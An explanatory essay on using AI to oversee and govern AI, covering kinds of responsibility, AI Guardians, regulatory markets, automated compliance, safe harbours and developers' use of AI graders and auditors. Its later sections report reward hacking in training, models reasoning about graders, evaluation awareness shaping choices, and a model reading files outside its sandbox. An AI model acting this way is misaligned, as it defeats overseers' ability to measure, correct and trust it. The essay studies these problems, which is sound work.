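# Using AI to govern AI: who is responsible for automated oversight?

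## What is automated oversight, and what kinds of responsibility are at stake?

Automated oversight is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to check other AI systems. One system does a task, such as writing software or settling insurance claims, while another scores its output, audits its records, monitors it as it runs or blocks some of its actions. The system that checks is called the AI overseer, and the one it checks is the overseen system. Organisations use AI overseers mainly because AI systems now do more, and work faster, than people can review. Some writers would also have AI help write and enforce the rules for AI.

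People have usually wanted oversight to prevent harm and to ensure that somebody answers for the harm that happens anyway. A machine can plausibly help with prevention, but it is much less clear that it can answer for harm, or that the people around it still can once it has taken over the checking.

### Governance, oversight and delegation

Governance is the making, applying and enforcing of rules. A parliament that passes an AI law is governing AI, and so is a company that decides what its own model may do. Oversight is the part of governance in which someone watches a particular system at work and steps in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people try to reduce the risks of using an AI system for some task to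 a tolerable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give the job to particular people and train them for it. A colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer, and neither is someone who sees the mistake but has no means of stopping it.

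Gaube and colleagues separate the task from the oversight of the task. For example, when an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, the radiologist who uses it to reach a diagnosis works in the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses, perhaps with software that flags likely errors, works in the oversight layer. Some oversight happens in real time, on single outputs, and some over weeks, when developers look for a slow decline in accuracy. In all these cases the software is an optional support for a person. Johann Laux, who studies how human oversight can work in practice, described oversight more simply on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, as people looking over the system's shoulder while it is in use. An AI overseer is oversight technology in the ordinary sense if it flags cases for a person who then looks and can act. But if nobody looks unless it flags something,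 the technology does most of what both descriptions reserve for people.

To delegate is to give someone or something else a task and the authority to do it. The person or organisation that delegates is the principal. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) recall the management writer Peter Drucker's advice to set goals and limits beforehand, keep out of the way during the work, and assess the results afterwards. This advice assumes that the manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct them in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal cannot count on this with an AI agent, and so has to spell out in advance the purposes and limits that a human employee would pick up from the workplace.

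Researchers disagree about whether responsibility can be transferred to an AI along with a task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define intelligent delegation to include a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability" between parties, each of which may be a human or an AI. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) regard talk of transferring moral duties or moral responsibility to AI as illegitimate, and warn that people could use it to shed their own duties. The two groups are partly addressing different questions, since Tomašev and colleagues have in mind networks of agents working under contract, where the practical question is who must make good a failed sub-task. Still, including the transfer of responsibility in the definition assumes something that needs an argument. It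 is safer to define "delegation" as the transfer of a task and authority, and to leave open whether responsibility is transferred too.

### What AI can do in governing AI

An AI system can take part in governance by advising, monitoring, deciding, or helping to design the rules. Advice is already common. Caputo (2025) supposes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that everyone who works in AI governance probably relies on chatbots, at least for research and editing. An adviser leaves the decision to the person who asked. A monitor checks what the system it oversees does and flags or blocks what looks wrong.

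A system makes a decision if its output takes effect without anyone's approval. For example, software inside ChatGPT determines how much computing power a user's request will get. Caputo also imagines an AI company that lets AI distribute its red-teaming effort (attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses), with a person signing off only on very large shifts. AI can help design the rules too, for instance by working out the point at which a company must carry out a full safety evaluation. Caputo would hand over much of the research and technical detail of that work to AI, while an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the result. Caputo sees this role in designing rules as new, because earlier technologies like the telegraph changed how officials coordinated their work but could not help draft the rules that governed them.

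These roles overlap. If nobody checks an adviser's advice, the adviser is in effect making the decision. A monitor that flags some cases to a manager also determines which cases the manager won't see.

### An example: the refused claim

Insurers already use arrangements of this kind. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle small claims for food that spoils in power cuts. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents share the work. One confirms the cover, another checks the weather, and another looks for fraud. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary, which a person uses to decide whether to pay. An executive says that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional". Elsewhere the company relies less on human review. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7%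 of German pet insurance claims went through fully automatically in 2025.

Now suppose an insurer goes a little further. Its AI agent, the *claims agent*, settles household claims from start to finish. A separate AI system, the *checker*, compares each settlement with company policy and flags any that seem to depart from it. A claims manager reviews the flagged cases and sees no others. An outside software company built both systems.

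A customer's pipe bursts, and the customer claims on a policy that covers bursts but excludes slow leaks. The plumber's report mentions old corrosion, so the claims agent wrongly classes the damage as a slow leak and refuses to pay. The checker compares the refusal with the policy, finds that slow leaks are excluded, and flags nothing. The customer cannot afford the repair, spends the winter in a damp house and falls ill. Allianz's Australian system would at least have sent the claim to a person, since it escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, but this insurer has no such step.

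### Who is responsible for the refusal?

In the causal sense, almost everyone is responsible, and so are the machines. Porter and colleagues, who build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome, even if it was not the main cause. By this test, the causes include the claims agent's mistake, the checker's failure to flag it, the insurer's choice to show the manager only flagged cases, and even the plumber's choice of words. Calling someone a cause is not yet a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect, and who may therefore not be to blame.

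Prospective responsibility is a duty, usually attached to a role, to guard against some kind of harm before it happens, as drivers must guard against collisions and surgeons against injury to their patients. The insurer has such a duty to guard against wrongful refusals, and the software company has one to supply a system that people can actually oversee. Porter and colleagues argue that the checker, as an AI system, can have the task of catching bad settlements but not a duty to do so, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, meaning a being that can act on moral reasons and be fairly held responsible for what it does. They also hold that people in a role should be required to do only what they can achieve. No manager can prevent refusals that never reach the screen, so a job description that includes "prevent wrongful refusals" is faulty.

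Once the harm has happened, the customer can demand reasons. To be answerable is to be open to a legitimate demand of this kind, and it does not presuppose guilt. The insurer might *justify* the refusal by showing that there was nothing wrong with it. Or it might *excuse* the refusal by conceding that it was wrong but arguing that blame would be unfair, perhaps because nobody could have known that the checker accepted the claims agent's classification without verifying it. Baum and colleagues hold that the demand is legitimate even if the principal took every reasonable precaution, and even if nobody can reconstruct why the AI system did what it did. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, holding that people answer for what reflects their judgment, so they have nothing to answer for if their judgment was faultless and the harm unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that anyone with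 a duty to guard against a type of harm had an earlier chance to take precautions against it, and that this chance is enough to make them answerable.

Their reply seems right for an insurer that chose to automate its refusals, but they develop it for a single human principal and leave organisations aside. Extending it to the insurer means accepting that an organisation can owe a moral answer. Porter and colleagues accept this, taking an organisation's moral agency to reduce ultimately to that of its members. Several parties can also owe a full answer at the same time, so the insurer still owes the customer one even if the software company does too.

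Blameworthiness is harder to establish. It means deserving blame for a wrong that one can neither justify nor excuse, and philosophers usually name two conditions for it, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes these as whether the person was acting freely and whether the person was aware of what he or she was doing. The manager seems to meet neither condition, having had no power over a refusal that the manager did not know existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control. The example shows why one might, since lacking the information left the manager without control.

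Ignorance does not always excuse, though. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. His mistake excuses him unless he had thrown away the instructions unread or ignored the warning sign above the button. Most philosophers accept that culpable ignorance is at most a partial excuse. So the manager's responsibility depends partly on what they did earlier. A manager who designed the flag-only arrangement, or who heard complaints about refusals and never sampled the unflagged cases, seems culpably ignorant in the same way as John with the unread instructions. That does not seem true of a manager who arrived last month and asked to see a sample but never got one.

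Philosophers disagree about what a person must have had in mind to be blameworthy. Some require a conscious belief, at the time, that the conduct was wrong, which would clear many people of blame. Others think a background belief is enough, or that the person need only have been able to foresee the harm. They also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. The insurer's directors probably didn't foresee an illness from a damp house. But if it is enough to foresee that *someone* would suffer from a wrongly refused claim, the directors who let refusals go out without human review easily meet the condition.

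Overseers' own sense of responsibility seems to reflect these conditions. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants watch a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible remedies, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable. In the last emergency, every choice led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and reported a weaker sense of having caused the crash and of understanding the situation. Whether people had two options or six made no difference. The study measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and its participants were novices in a simulation. The claims manager, however, has less control over an unflagged refusal than any of them had over the drone, because the manager has no option to select at all.

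Liability is a matter of law and does not always coincide with blame. To win a negligence case in a common-law country such as England or the United States, the customer must show that the insurer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The customer may do better to sue for breach of contract, since the insurer has withheld a payment it promised. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong. Neither the claims agent nor the checker can be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation, points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. If the agent is an AI system, some person or company has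 to commit to paying for the liability it takes on.

The remaining kind of responsibility is accountability. Philosophers often use the word to mean openness to blame, but Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives it an institutional sense that is more useful here. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The insurer is accountable in this sense to the courts and its regulator, and the manager is accountable to the manager's superiors. Bovens argues that transparency is not enough, because information can be open to everyone without anyone in particular examining it. Even if the checker keeps a perfect log of every settlement, nobody has given an account until a body with the power to ask questions reads the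 log.

The insurer also cannot escape accountability by pointing to the claims manager, who did not approve the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, including freezes on customers' accounts. Under data protection law, the organisation remains accountable for the freezes even though the reviewer approved them, and the approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed.

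### Two questions in one

The question of who is responsible for automated oversight therefore contains two questions. The first is whether an AI overseer can do the work of oversight. Answering it takes evidence about how many wrongful refusals the checker catches, how many it misses, and whether it tends to miss the same ones that the claims agent gets wrong. The second is whether an AI overseer can bear responsibility for that work. If Porter and colleagues are right that such a system has tasks but no duties, a lower error rate would not make it responsible. Even if the checker caught every wrongful refusal but one, that customer would still need a person to answer for the mistake, and if no such person exists, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Conversely, someone can bear the responsibility without doing the work, as when a manager holds the title of overseer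 and answers for the oversight but catches no wrongful refusals.

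## Why do some people propose that AI should help to govern AI?

Some people who want AI to help govern AI say that oversight cannot work without it, some that it would make oversight much cheaper, and some that it would make oversight better. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an AI overseer that costs a tenth as much as a human one may still miss more wrongful refusals.

### AI Guardians

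The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni made an early version of the proposal in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016). They called for "AI Guardians", programs that check whether other AI systems still follow their programmers' guidelines and correct those that don't. They gave three reasons why people could not do this alone. AI systems keep learning after their release, and nobody can track the changes in real time. The systems are also opaque, sometimes because a company keeps its code secret and sometimes because even the programmers cannot understand it. And they act on their own, as when an automatic brake stops a car without any input from the driver.

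The Etzionis described several types of guardian. An interrogator works out why something went wrong, such as a series of drone crashes. An auditor reviews decisions, such as a hospital system's advice on treating patients in intensive care. A monitor keeps a self-driving car from learning to speed from human drivers. An enforcer warns a military contractor that hackers keep breaking into its computers. If the contractor does nothing, the enforcer alerts its clients or suspends its security clearance. An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and guides that person's other systems accordingly, for instance by having financial software invest only in socially responsible companies. The last two fit the idea of an AI overseer less well, since the enforcer polices a company and the ethics bot supplies values for other systems to follow.

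In *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), the Etzionis imagine a bank whose lending program turns down Black applicants with credit scores as good as those of white applicants it accepts. The bank had told its supplier not to use race, or stand-ins for race such as zip codes. A court has to decide whether the programmers built the bias in anyway or the program picked it up from the data. The Etzionis argue that no expert witness could tell, because nobody can trace the program's steps and the program keeps no record of them. They conclude that the court needs an "interrogator", another AI program that can examine the lending program.

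An interrogator might well find out which inputs led to the refusals. It could not settle whether anyone at the bank meant to discriminate, because intent is a fact about people, which courts look for in emails, instructions and testimony. The example also doesn't show that AI oversight is necessary, since the bank could have used a simpler model that a person can follow, or kept the records that the court is missing. AI oversight becomes necessary only when someone decides to run a system that people cannot check, and whoever made that decision can be asked to defend it.

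The Etzionis also claim that guardians would need only a tiny fraction of the time and money that human reviewers need, and would be less likely to misuse private data because they have "no motives or interests of their own". They give no figures for the savings, and the company that builds a guardian does have interests. In the example of the refused insurance claim, one software company built both the claims agent and the checker, so every fault the checker finds is a fault in the company's own product.

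A guardian that learns, is opaque and acts on its own needs oversight for the same three reasons as the AI it guards. The Etzionis reply that a guardian can be simpler than the system it guards, as a circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring and appliances in a house. This works for a monitor that compares a car's speed with the legal limit, but not for an interrogator that must determine whether a bank learned of a customer's cancer from stolen medical records or guessed it from the purchase of a wig. The Etzionis also expect that guardians will have to become smarter as the systems they oversee improve. They admit that they have no new answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians, and hope for an off-switch that people can easily find.

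*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* argues that people must keep the final authority over AI systems. It holds that the people who build and use these systems are responsible for them, and so should control their design, operation and oversight. But this authority is fairly limited in practice. If a driver overrides a self-driving car and then drives dangerously, the monitoring program might pull the car over and stop it. The driver can escape the monitor only by not using the car. So people decide whether to run the system, but the monitor may overrule them on particular decisions.

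### Regulatory markets

The Etzionis expected manufacturers, users, courts and police to use guardians, but said little about why anyone would invest in good ones. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, try to supply that incentive. They think governments have a technical deficit, because officials lack the knowledge to turn a phrase like "human oversight" into a test that a system can pass or fail. Governments therefore leave the details to private standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit. Most of the experts on the standards committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and members of the public have to pay to read them.

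Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch. In insurance, for example, a government might cap the share of valid claims that insurers refuse. One private regulator might use AI to sample insurers' settlements each night, while another might ask panels of people to review cases. Insurers would choose between them on cost and efficiency. A regulator whose clients refused too many valid claims would risk losing its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would draw money and engineers into regulatory technology, including AI tools, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build.

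This argument about incentives gives some reason to expect better tools in future, but it isn't evidence that the nightly AI sample would beat the human panels. A private regulator could also win a licence without using AI at all. The scheme does, however, require a government that can measure outcomes for itself. Car accidents are fairly easy to count, but wrongful refusals are much harder because someone has to reopen cases that nobody flagged. Counting doesn't help with a catastrophe that might happen only once, so the government would have to rely on testing the regulator's methods before granting a licence.

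Because companies choose their regulator, a private regulator also has a reason to go easy on them. Hadfield and Clark take this risk seriously. They disclose that Hadfield advises OpenAI and that Clark co-founded Anthropic. They recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had far too little money for its own oversight work. They reply that a government would find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies. That may be true, but the government would still have to pay people to oversee them.

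California has since enacted a voluntary version of the idea. Under the law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Companies may pay the organisations that assess them, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. Unlike in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, no company has to hire one. A draft federal bill would require large developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed organisation twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

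### Automated compliance

Other writers start from what it costs companies to comply with regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. They generally disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI will do a growing share of compliance work cheaply. They call this automated compliance, and argue that it makes the trade-off between regulating too early and too late less severe.

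Proponents expect AI agents to do much of the technical work that AI safety rules might require. This work includes attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running safety tests, defending the model against theft, helping to explain its decisions, and doing some of the training that makes it behave as intended. Agents could also track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, file transparency reports, train staff, and write to regulators.

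Some tasks would remain even with automation. An AI agent that works only on a computer cannot physically guard a data centre. If a rule requires people to attack the model themselves, AI cannot do it for them. And if a rule makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), automation cannot shorten the wait.

Ohm (2025) goes much further in *Toward Compliance Zero*. He predicts that AI will push the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. His main example is the EU's AI Act, which is as long as a novel but which a language model can summarise in seconds. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems involve documents, such as technical descriptions, risk assessments and instructions for use, which language models can write quickly. Ohm concedes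 that cybersecurity will still need human experts for now.

Ohm's claim covers only the work of showing and organising compliance, not the cost of changing what a company does. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, he would not count the work the police must do to dismantle their systems and find other ways to investigate. O'Keefe and Frazier do count the cost of re-engineering a product, which is one reason to expect their total to stay higher. They are also less optimistic than Ohm about how much of the work AI can automate, and they point out that a company that must comply today still bears the current cost, even if that cost will fall later.

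Ohm answers doubts about AI's competence by arguing that if AI makes too many mistakes for routine compliance work, it is dangerous enough to need strict regulation anyway. That may be a good argument for regulating AI, but in that case Ohm can no longer claim that compliance will be cheap.

Lower cost is the most plausible of the claims made for AI in governance, at least for paperwork. But some paperwork, such as a legally required assessment of a product's risks, is meant partly to make people at the company think. If an AI system writes the assessment and nobody reads it, the company saves money but nobody there has to consider the risks. Ohm makes a similar point when he notes that AI cannot fully automate rules that require people to deal with one another, such as a duty to consult the public or put a matter before the board. He also warns that lawmakers might respond to cheap compliance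 by writing laws too complex for anyone to understand. If legislators want a particular person to think about a risk, they will probably have to say so in the law.

### Rules that wait for the tools

If compliance is expensive now but will be cheap later, a legislature could pass a rule and delay when it takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it.

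They illustrate it with an imaginary law that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain models without permission. The law would cover a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing power and it gave dangerous help to people without advanced training in biology. The help would count as dangerous if it raised such a person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halved the cost, compared with having only the internet. At present, testing for this relies heavily on human experts, which a large firm can afford more easily than a small one. So the law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to

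- determine whether the law covers a given model;
- wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models that the law does not cover, and miss no more than 1% of those it does;
- be available to every affected firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produce a summary that people can easily interpret and review.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer these figures only as an illustration. If a thousand models took the test and ten were dangerous, a test that just met the standard would probably catch all ten. It would also flag about ten of the 990 harmless models, so a flagged model would be as likely to be harmless as dangerous, which makes human review of the summary essential. Showing that the test meets the standard would also be hard. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to see it catch about three hundred of them without a miss,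 and it is not obvious where that many would come from.

The trigger would cap the cost of compliance for every firm the rule covers, whereas most proposed AI rules limit the burden by exempting firms that spend little on computing. It would also give developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools. Its main drawback, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that dangerous models may arrive before cheap tests for them do. In their example, a company could lawfully export a model that helps amateurs to make pathogens because nobody had yet found a way to test it for $10,000. The companies best placed to build the test may also be the ones that do not want the rule. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest ways to speed up development of the tools, such as subsidised computing power and advance promises to buy the tools, but these would shorten the delay without eliminating it.

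A trigger also affects only the legal duty. A company that suspects its model could help someone make a pathogen has a strong moral reason to investigate, even if doing so is expensive.

### What would a compliance tool have to do?

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, set out design goals for such tools. Like the Etzionis, they think that people cannot keep up with AI systems. A single system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers change it constantly, so a human assessor's report may be out of date by the time it is finished. They conclude that automated compliance is inevitable, even apart from cost.

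In their design, an *Inspector* examines the AI system and diagnoses any breach of the rules, and a *Mechanic* fixes the breach, for example by correcting a dataset or retraining a model. The Inspector then checks the repair, and the process repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. If they cannot resolve a breach, the controlling program may have to pause the AI system.

The Inspector needs complete and current information about the system, and a way to verify what outside suppliers report. It must work quickly and make few mistakes. Marino and Lane regard passing a system that breaks the rules as an especially serious mistake, because the Mechanic will then leave the fault alone and it may harm people. The Mechanic needs a tool for every possible breach, and must weigh each repair against its cost and its effect on performance. Some of these tools do not yet exist.

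Marino and Lane set out a research plan and report no results. They propose to test future tools on complete snapshots of AI systems, some compliant and some not, with human experts labelling the faults. Several of the tests also assume an Inspector already known to be reliable, which researchers have yet to build. Marino and Lane accept that their whole approach would face serious problems if compliance is often a matter of judgment, with no objectively right answer. For example, the AI Act requires human oversight, and the Inspector has to check that suitable arrangements for it exist, yet critics say that nobody knows how to measure whether such arrangements work.

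Their argument for inevitability has the same weakness as the Etzionis'. It shows that human assessors cannot keep pace with systems that change every day, but not that a reliable Inspector is possible. If one isn't possible, a regulator could instead require developers to change their systems less often.

Marino and Lane suggest a useful safeguard in which the developer runs the Mechanic and an auditor or regulator runs the Inspector. The Inspector would then be independent of the company it checks. However, an outsider may see less of the system and so give a vaguer diagnosis.

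### When the regulator automates too

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to work on the government's side as well. A company's AI could comment on draft rules and a regulator's AI could analyse the comments, letting officials compare many more versions of a rule than they can now. A company's AI could also ask the regulator's AI whether a plan would be lawful and get an answer almost at once. To encourage frank questions, the system could keep the company's information from human officials unless a dispute arose.

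Companies would probably welcome this, and they might break fewer rules if advice were instant. But if no official reads the exchange, the company has not given an account of itself, just as the insurer has not if nobody reads its log. The agency would also have to decide in advance whether to stand behind advice that none of its staff has seen. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that many governance tasks should stay with people, and cite Caputo on the risks of handing those tasks to AI.

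### Safe harbours and the duty of care

O'Keefe and Frazier's most consequential suggestion for responsibility is a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to firms that properly use a compliance tool approved by a regulator. They describe three possible forms of protection. The regulator might inspect these firms less often or less invasively. It might presume that they complied with the rules unless someone proves otherwise. Or a statute might treat use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits.

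Suppose a regulator had approved the checker that missed the refused insurance claim, and the insurer had installed it properly. With fewer inspections, officials would be less likely to discover that the checker never checks the claims agent's classifications. Under a presumption of compliance, anyone who challenged the insurer would have to prove the fault, and most of the evidence would be in the insurer's files. If use of the checker were conclusive evidence of care, the customer could not sue for negligence over the illness, but could still sue for breach of contract.

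Ordinarily, a duty of care requires a firm to respond to what it knows, so a careful insurer investigates when customers complain that the checker overlooks wrongful refusals. Under the conclusive form, using the approved tool counts as proof of care, which gives the insurer much less legal reason to investigate. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to firms that mislead the tool or knowingly manipulate it, but an insurer that notices a fault and keeps quiet does neither. A legislature could close this gap by making protection depend on reporting known faults and acting on them.

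There are good reasons to offer some protection. Firms are more likely to pay for a tool if it gives them legal certainty, and a small firm may be better at following an approved method than at inventing its own. Approval also makes the regulator answerable for the tool it has vouched for. However, if every insurer uses the same approved checker, they will all miss the same kind of refusal. O'Keefe and Frazier want several competing suppliers so that prices stay down, and having several would also make an industry-wide blind spot less likely.

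California's legislators faced a similar choice with SB 813, although that bill would have protected developers for being certified by an approved organisation, not for using an AI tool. In April 2025, the law firm Pillsbury described certification as a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. By May, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), the bill created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its backers planned to change the type of protection again.

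The version that became law in September 2026 is even weaker. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can therefore count the audit in the company's favour and still ask how the company handled complaints.

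## What oversight does AI already perform, and how reliable is it?

AI developers already use AI to oversee their own models. It grades a model's answers during training, tests the model before release, and reads records of what the model does after release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a good deal about this in 2026, so much of the public evidence is a company's description of its own work.

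The technology is spreading beyond developers' internal use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people are using them, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use at a major provider. Although most of these methods use available technology, Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself and wants to evade the controls.

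### Graders in training

Developers teach a language model much of its behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a simple program, such as one that checks whether code runs, or another AI model. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an influential method that uses an AI grader. An AI model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written list of principles. Developers then train another model on many such choices to predict which answers fit, and its predictions serve as the reward. People write the principles but do not judge individual answers for harm.

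AI overseers also look for faults in the training itself. A model sometimes learns to earn reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic described its checks for this in the system card (a report on testing, published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples from every step of training and looked for cases where the new model had taken answers from outside the task. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, occurring in roughly a fifth of episodes.

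These figures depend on Opus 4.8's judgment, and the same card describes how such checks can fail. Some training tasks opened at a login screen without supplying a password, and the training rewarded the model for guessing one. Staff noticed this by reading transcripts, then audited every training task that involved operating a computer and found that about half either encouraged cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had searched new tasks for such openings before using them, but with older models, which could not find some of the tricks that a more capable model found later. AI classifiers had trouble too, because in a complicated task it is often unclear what counts as cheating. Anthropic reports that weaker models find more of the openings when given much more computing time, which partly makes up for their lower ability.

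A model may also start to reason about the grader during training. Early in reinforcement learning, most of Mythos 5.1's longer coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the task had never mentioned. In tasks meant to teach good conduct, the share of episodes with such reasoning was only about 5% at the end of training, but Anthropic considers it more worrying in those tasks because it could undermine oversight. If a model behaves well because it predicts that it will be graded, it may behave differently otherwise.

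### Automated audits before release

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated audit sessions based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model might play a user who wants help with fraud, or give the model under test access to a computer and an opportunity to misuse it. The investigator can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A separate judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen traits, such as dishonesty or willingness to act without approval.

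In the audit of Mythos 5.1, its predecessor, Mythos 5, was both the judge and one of the two investigators. The other investigator was a variant of Mythos 5 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. So one model did most of the work of examining its successor. People read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts generated in the whole assessment. Anthropic uses the audit scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute numbers depend on the choice of scenarios.

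The card lists the audit's likely blind spots. The audit includes few very long tasks and few in which several AI agents work together, and most of its conversations are in English. An outside company testing Fable 5.1 found that, in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it. The company then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic rated the incident as minor because the model concealed nothing and altered nothing outside the test, but it acknowledges that external evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its own evaluations had missed.

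A model may not behave in an audit as it would elsewhere. The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes a further layer of AI oversight, in which an investigator uses readings of the model's internal activity to look for signs that it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an AI judge concluded this suspicion had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, and this complaint seems fair to me.

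 If suspicion makes a model more careful, the audit scores are too flattering, and nobody can correct them without knowing by how much.

Some models have helped to run their own tests. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to repair the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company warned that this could let a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions, influence the tools meant to measure it. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's training and diagnose its test results. OpenAI presented this mostly as a gain in speed.

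### A model reviews the company's report

Anthropic also asks Claude to check what the company tells the public. For the Mythos 5.1 system card, staff gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Its review called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but noted some omissions, including two incidents that outside partners had observed. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and replied that it needed other parties' permission to describe those incidents. Other Anthropic system cards contain a similar review, which the company describes as an experimental source of extra assurance.

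Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, includes a more critical review, which is described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mythos 5, a Claude model, wrote the review in 24 minutes with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review first notes that a Claude model is assessing an assessment of Claude models. It calls one section of the report "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also says that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that the company had blacked out an incident the public could have learned from if it had been described more abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time,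 but published the report anyway.

The AI reviewer found real faults, and the company deserves credit for publishing them, but nothing obliged the company to fix them. In Bovens's terms, the review provided information but no forum that could impose consequences.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the same report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's reviewers worked only from the company's report, whereas the AI reviewer, Anthropic's own product, had access to the internal record. METR expects different terms in future.

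### Monitors that watch agents at work

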